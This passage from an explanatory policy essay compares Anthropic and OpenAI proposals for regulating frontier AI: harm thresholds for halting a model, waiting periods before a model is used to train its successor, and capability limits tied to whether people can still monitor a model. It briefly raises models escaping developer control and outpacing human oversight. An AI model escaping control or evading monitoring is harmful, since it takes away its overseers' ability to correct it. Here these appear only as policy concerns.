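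If such a law had been in force in June, and its limits had also applied to export controls, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 created a near-term risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is accurate, Commerce would probably have failed. Officials who feared a larger bypass later would have had to wait until they could show one.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that tests and audits will change much under either approach unless the law specifies who judges the results and what happens after a bad one. The leading laboratories already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, so a new duty to test adds little by itself.

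### How grave the harm must be

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The amounts follow California's SB 53, where they help define what a developer must assess and report, but in the bill they determine when the government may take a product off the market.

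One argument for setting a high threshold for a halt is that a mistaken halt could cost a developer months of sales and deprive its customers of a tool they rely on, while a mistaken report takes up some staff time.

The News International says reporters considered the bar high, and Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory has caused deaths or damage on that scale. The power could still be useful, because the judge would consider what a model might do soon, not just what models have done. The bigger obstacle is proof, since a new danger has no record of past harm and tests of the strongest models increasingly end in a judgement call, as Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons did. If experts disagreed, a judge might well refuse.

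Like other harm thresholds, these amounts leave out likelihood. One model might have a 1% chance of enabling a $50 billion attack this year, and another a 90% chance of enabling a $900 million attack. The second has the higher expected damage, $810 million compared with $500 million, but only the first could exceed the bill's amount. The word "foreseeable" would have to serve as the test of probability, and courts would decide what it means.

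A statute would also have to say whether to add up smaller harms from separate incidents, since SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident. Cybercrime is more likely to cause many modest losses than one enormous one, so this rule could matter more than whether the threshold is $1 billion or, say, $500 million.

The draft bill's list of dangers is narrower than the list was in June. Anthropic's framework covers four kinds of risk, including automated AI research, which Baker Botts says is not among the bill's grounds for halting a model. A model that greatly accelerated the development of its successors would therefore have to pose a risk of an attack or an escape before Commerce could act. Yet Amodei proposed a waiting period a few weeks later because of this danger of automated research.

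Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. Anthropic's numbers may be too high, but with them Congress at least has specific figures to change.

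### Limits on release, internal use or training

In June both companies focused on release, though OpenAI also wanted outside assessors to examine models in internal use periodically. By 30 November both wanted limits on development itself, but Amodei's main new idea centers on a period of time and OpenAI's on a level of capability.

Amodei's five proposed principles would require developers to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement, and slow the advance of the most capable models. According to Common Dreams, developers would have to complete the risk assessment before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

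The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay would give people time to study a model before it is used to build the next one. Of the three developers, only A would be likely to face the limit, since B and C do not build models that advance the frontier.

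Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay was not caused by a security incident and had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The article also mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

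Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a legal waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would take 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back ten days. The delay is longer if each generation improves more on the last, and it recurs with every generation. The forecast of 126 days is only a rough guide, because it depends heavily on assumptions about how fast AI can speed up its own development.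 Even so, a two-month wait would probably not provide the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about in September.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer lame because he considers the danger so great that only a stop would be adequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control.

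Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks developers can build AI safely, expects great benefits from it and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not wait, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. This is the most serious drawback of his own proposal, and a full stop would lose more of the lead unless China stopped too.

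Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a company had waited. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators with employee-level access could check both. But Zvi reports that laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

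In the OpenAI memo, Altman and Brockman raise the broader worry that even a perfectly aligned system, one that acts as people intend, might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the two principles they draw from this. The first is that society should set limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

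InfoCom reports that OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Those details include who enforces the limits and what part governments play.

Anyone with access to the company's records can verify that it observed a waiting period, but unless an agency extends the period, it ends even if nobody has shown the model to be safe. OpenAI's condition could hold a model back for as long as the safeguards fall short. That is the better design in principle, but it is much further from being usable because someone would first have to define each threshold and decide what counts as proof. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and extending it until the developer has shown that it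 can still monitor the model.

### Facts, values and commercial interest

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. Researchers can study how well compute predicts dangerous ability, how many models CAISI could test in a year and how far a waiting period would slow AI research. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Two people could agree that a model has a 1% chance of enabling a disaster and still disagree about whether a judge should stop its sale, because one fears the disaster more and the other fears the government more. The question of how much smarter than people AI should become is almost entirely about values, and OpenAI says society has to answer it.

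Financial and institutional self-interest shapes these disagreements. OpenAI's blueprint would let the company keep to its release dates when CAISI is late. Anthropic has particular reason to want a judge between itself and federal agencies. Quartz reports that the government moved to put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

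Amodei's November essay also appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already listed the pre-training delay as a business risk in its October prospectus. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, but it also means Anthropic later presented an old decision as new evidence of restraint.

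Critics often describe these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated the charge in November. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argues that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the law and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it.

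In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation and says Anthropic has argued for regulation in spite of it. The framework's design is a better answer. If evaluation, security and reporting cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of A's revenue but 40% of B's. Anthropic's money test exempts B until it earns $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on R&D. At $500 million, the same cost would be 4% of its revenue. Companies that wanted to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them. The June essay also asks for protections against arbitrary decisions by officials, and the draft bill has a judge make the final decision.

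This answer covers start-ups well but is less complete for companies about to become large. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth at the point where a new company reaches the frontier. OpenAI promises in its blueprint not to lock today's industry structure into law, but she finds nothing in the document that would ensure this.

The companies could also gain if federal law overrode state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working tests, the state rules would be gone with nothing yet in their place. Anthropic said in June that it opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework, but its draft bill would displace some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. On 30 November, in a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei wrote that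 a federal law should mainly set a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. If he means that, Anthropic will have to narrow its bill or explain why those state rules are an exception.

Khan's most important warning is that companies could weaken a strict law by influencing its tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. Whoever defines these measures largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs the developers' help because they have most of the expertise, but Khan wants it to publish its methods, let independent researchers validate them and keep the final wording under government control.
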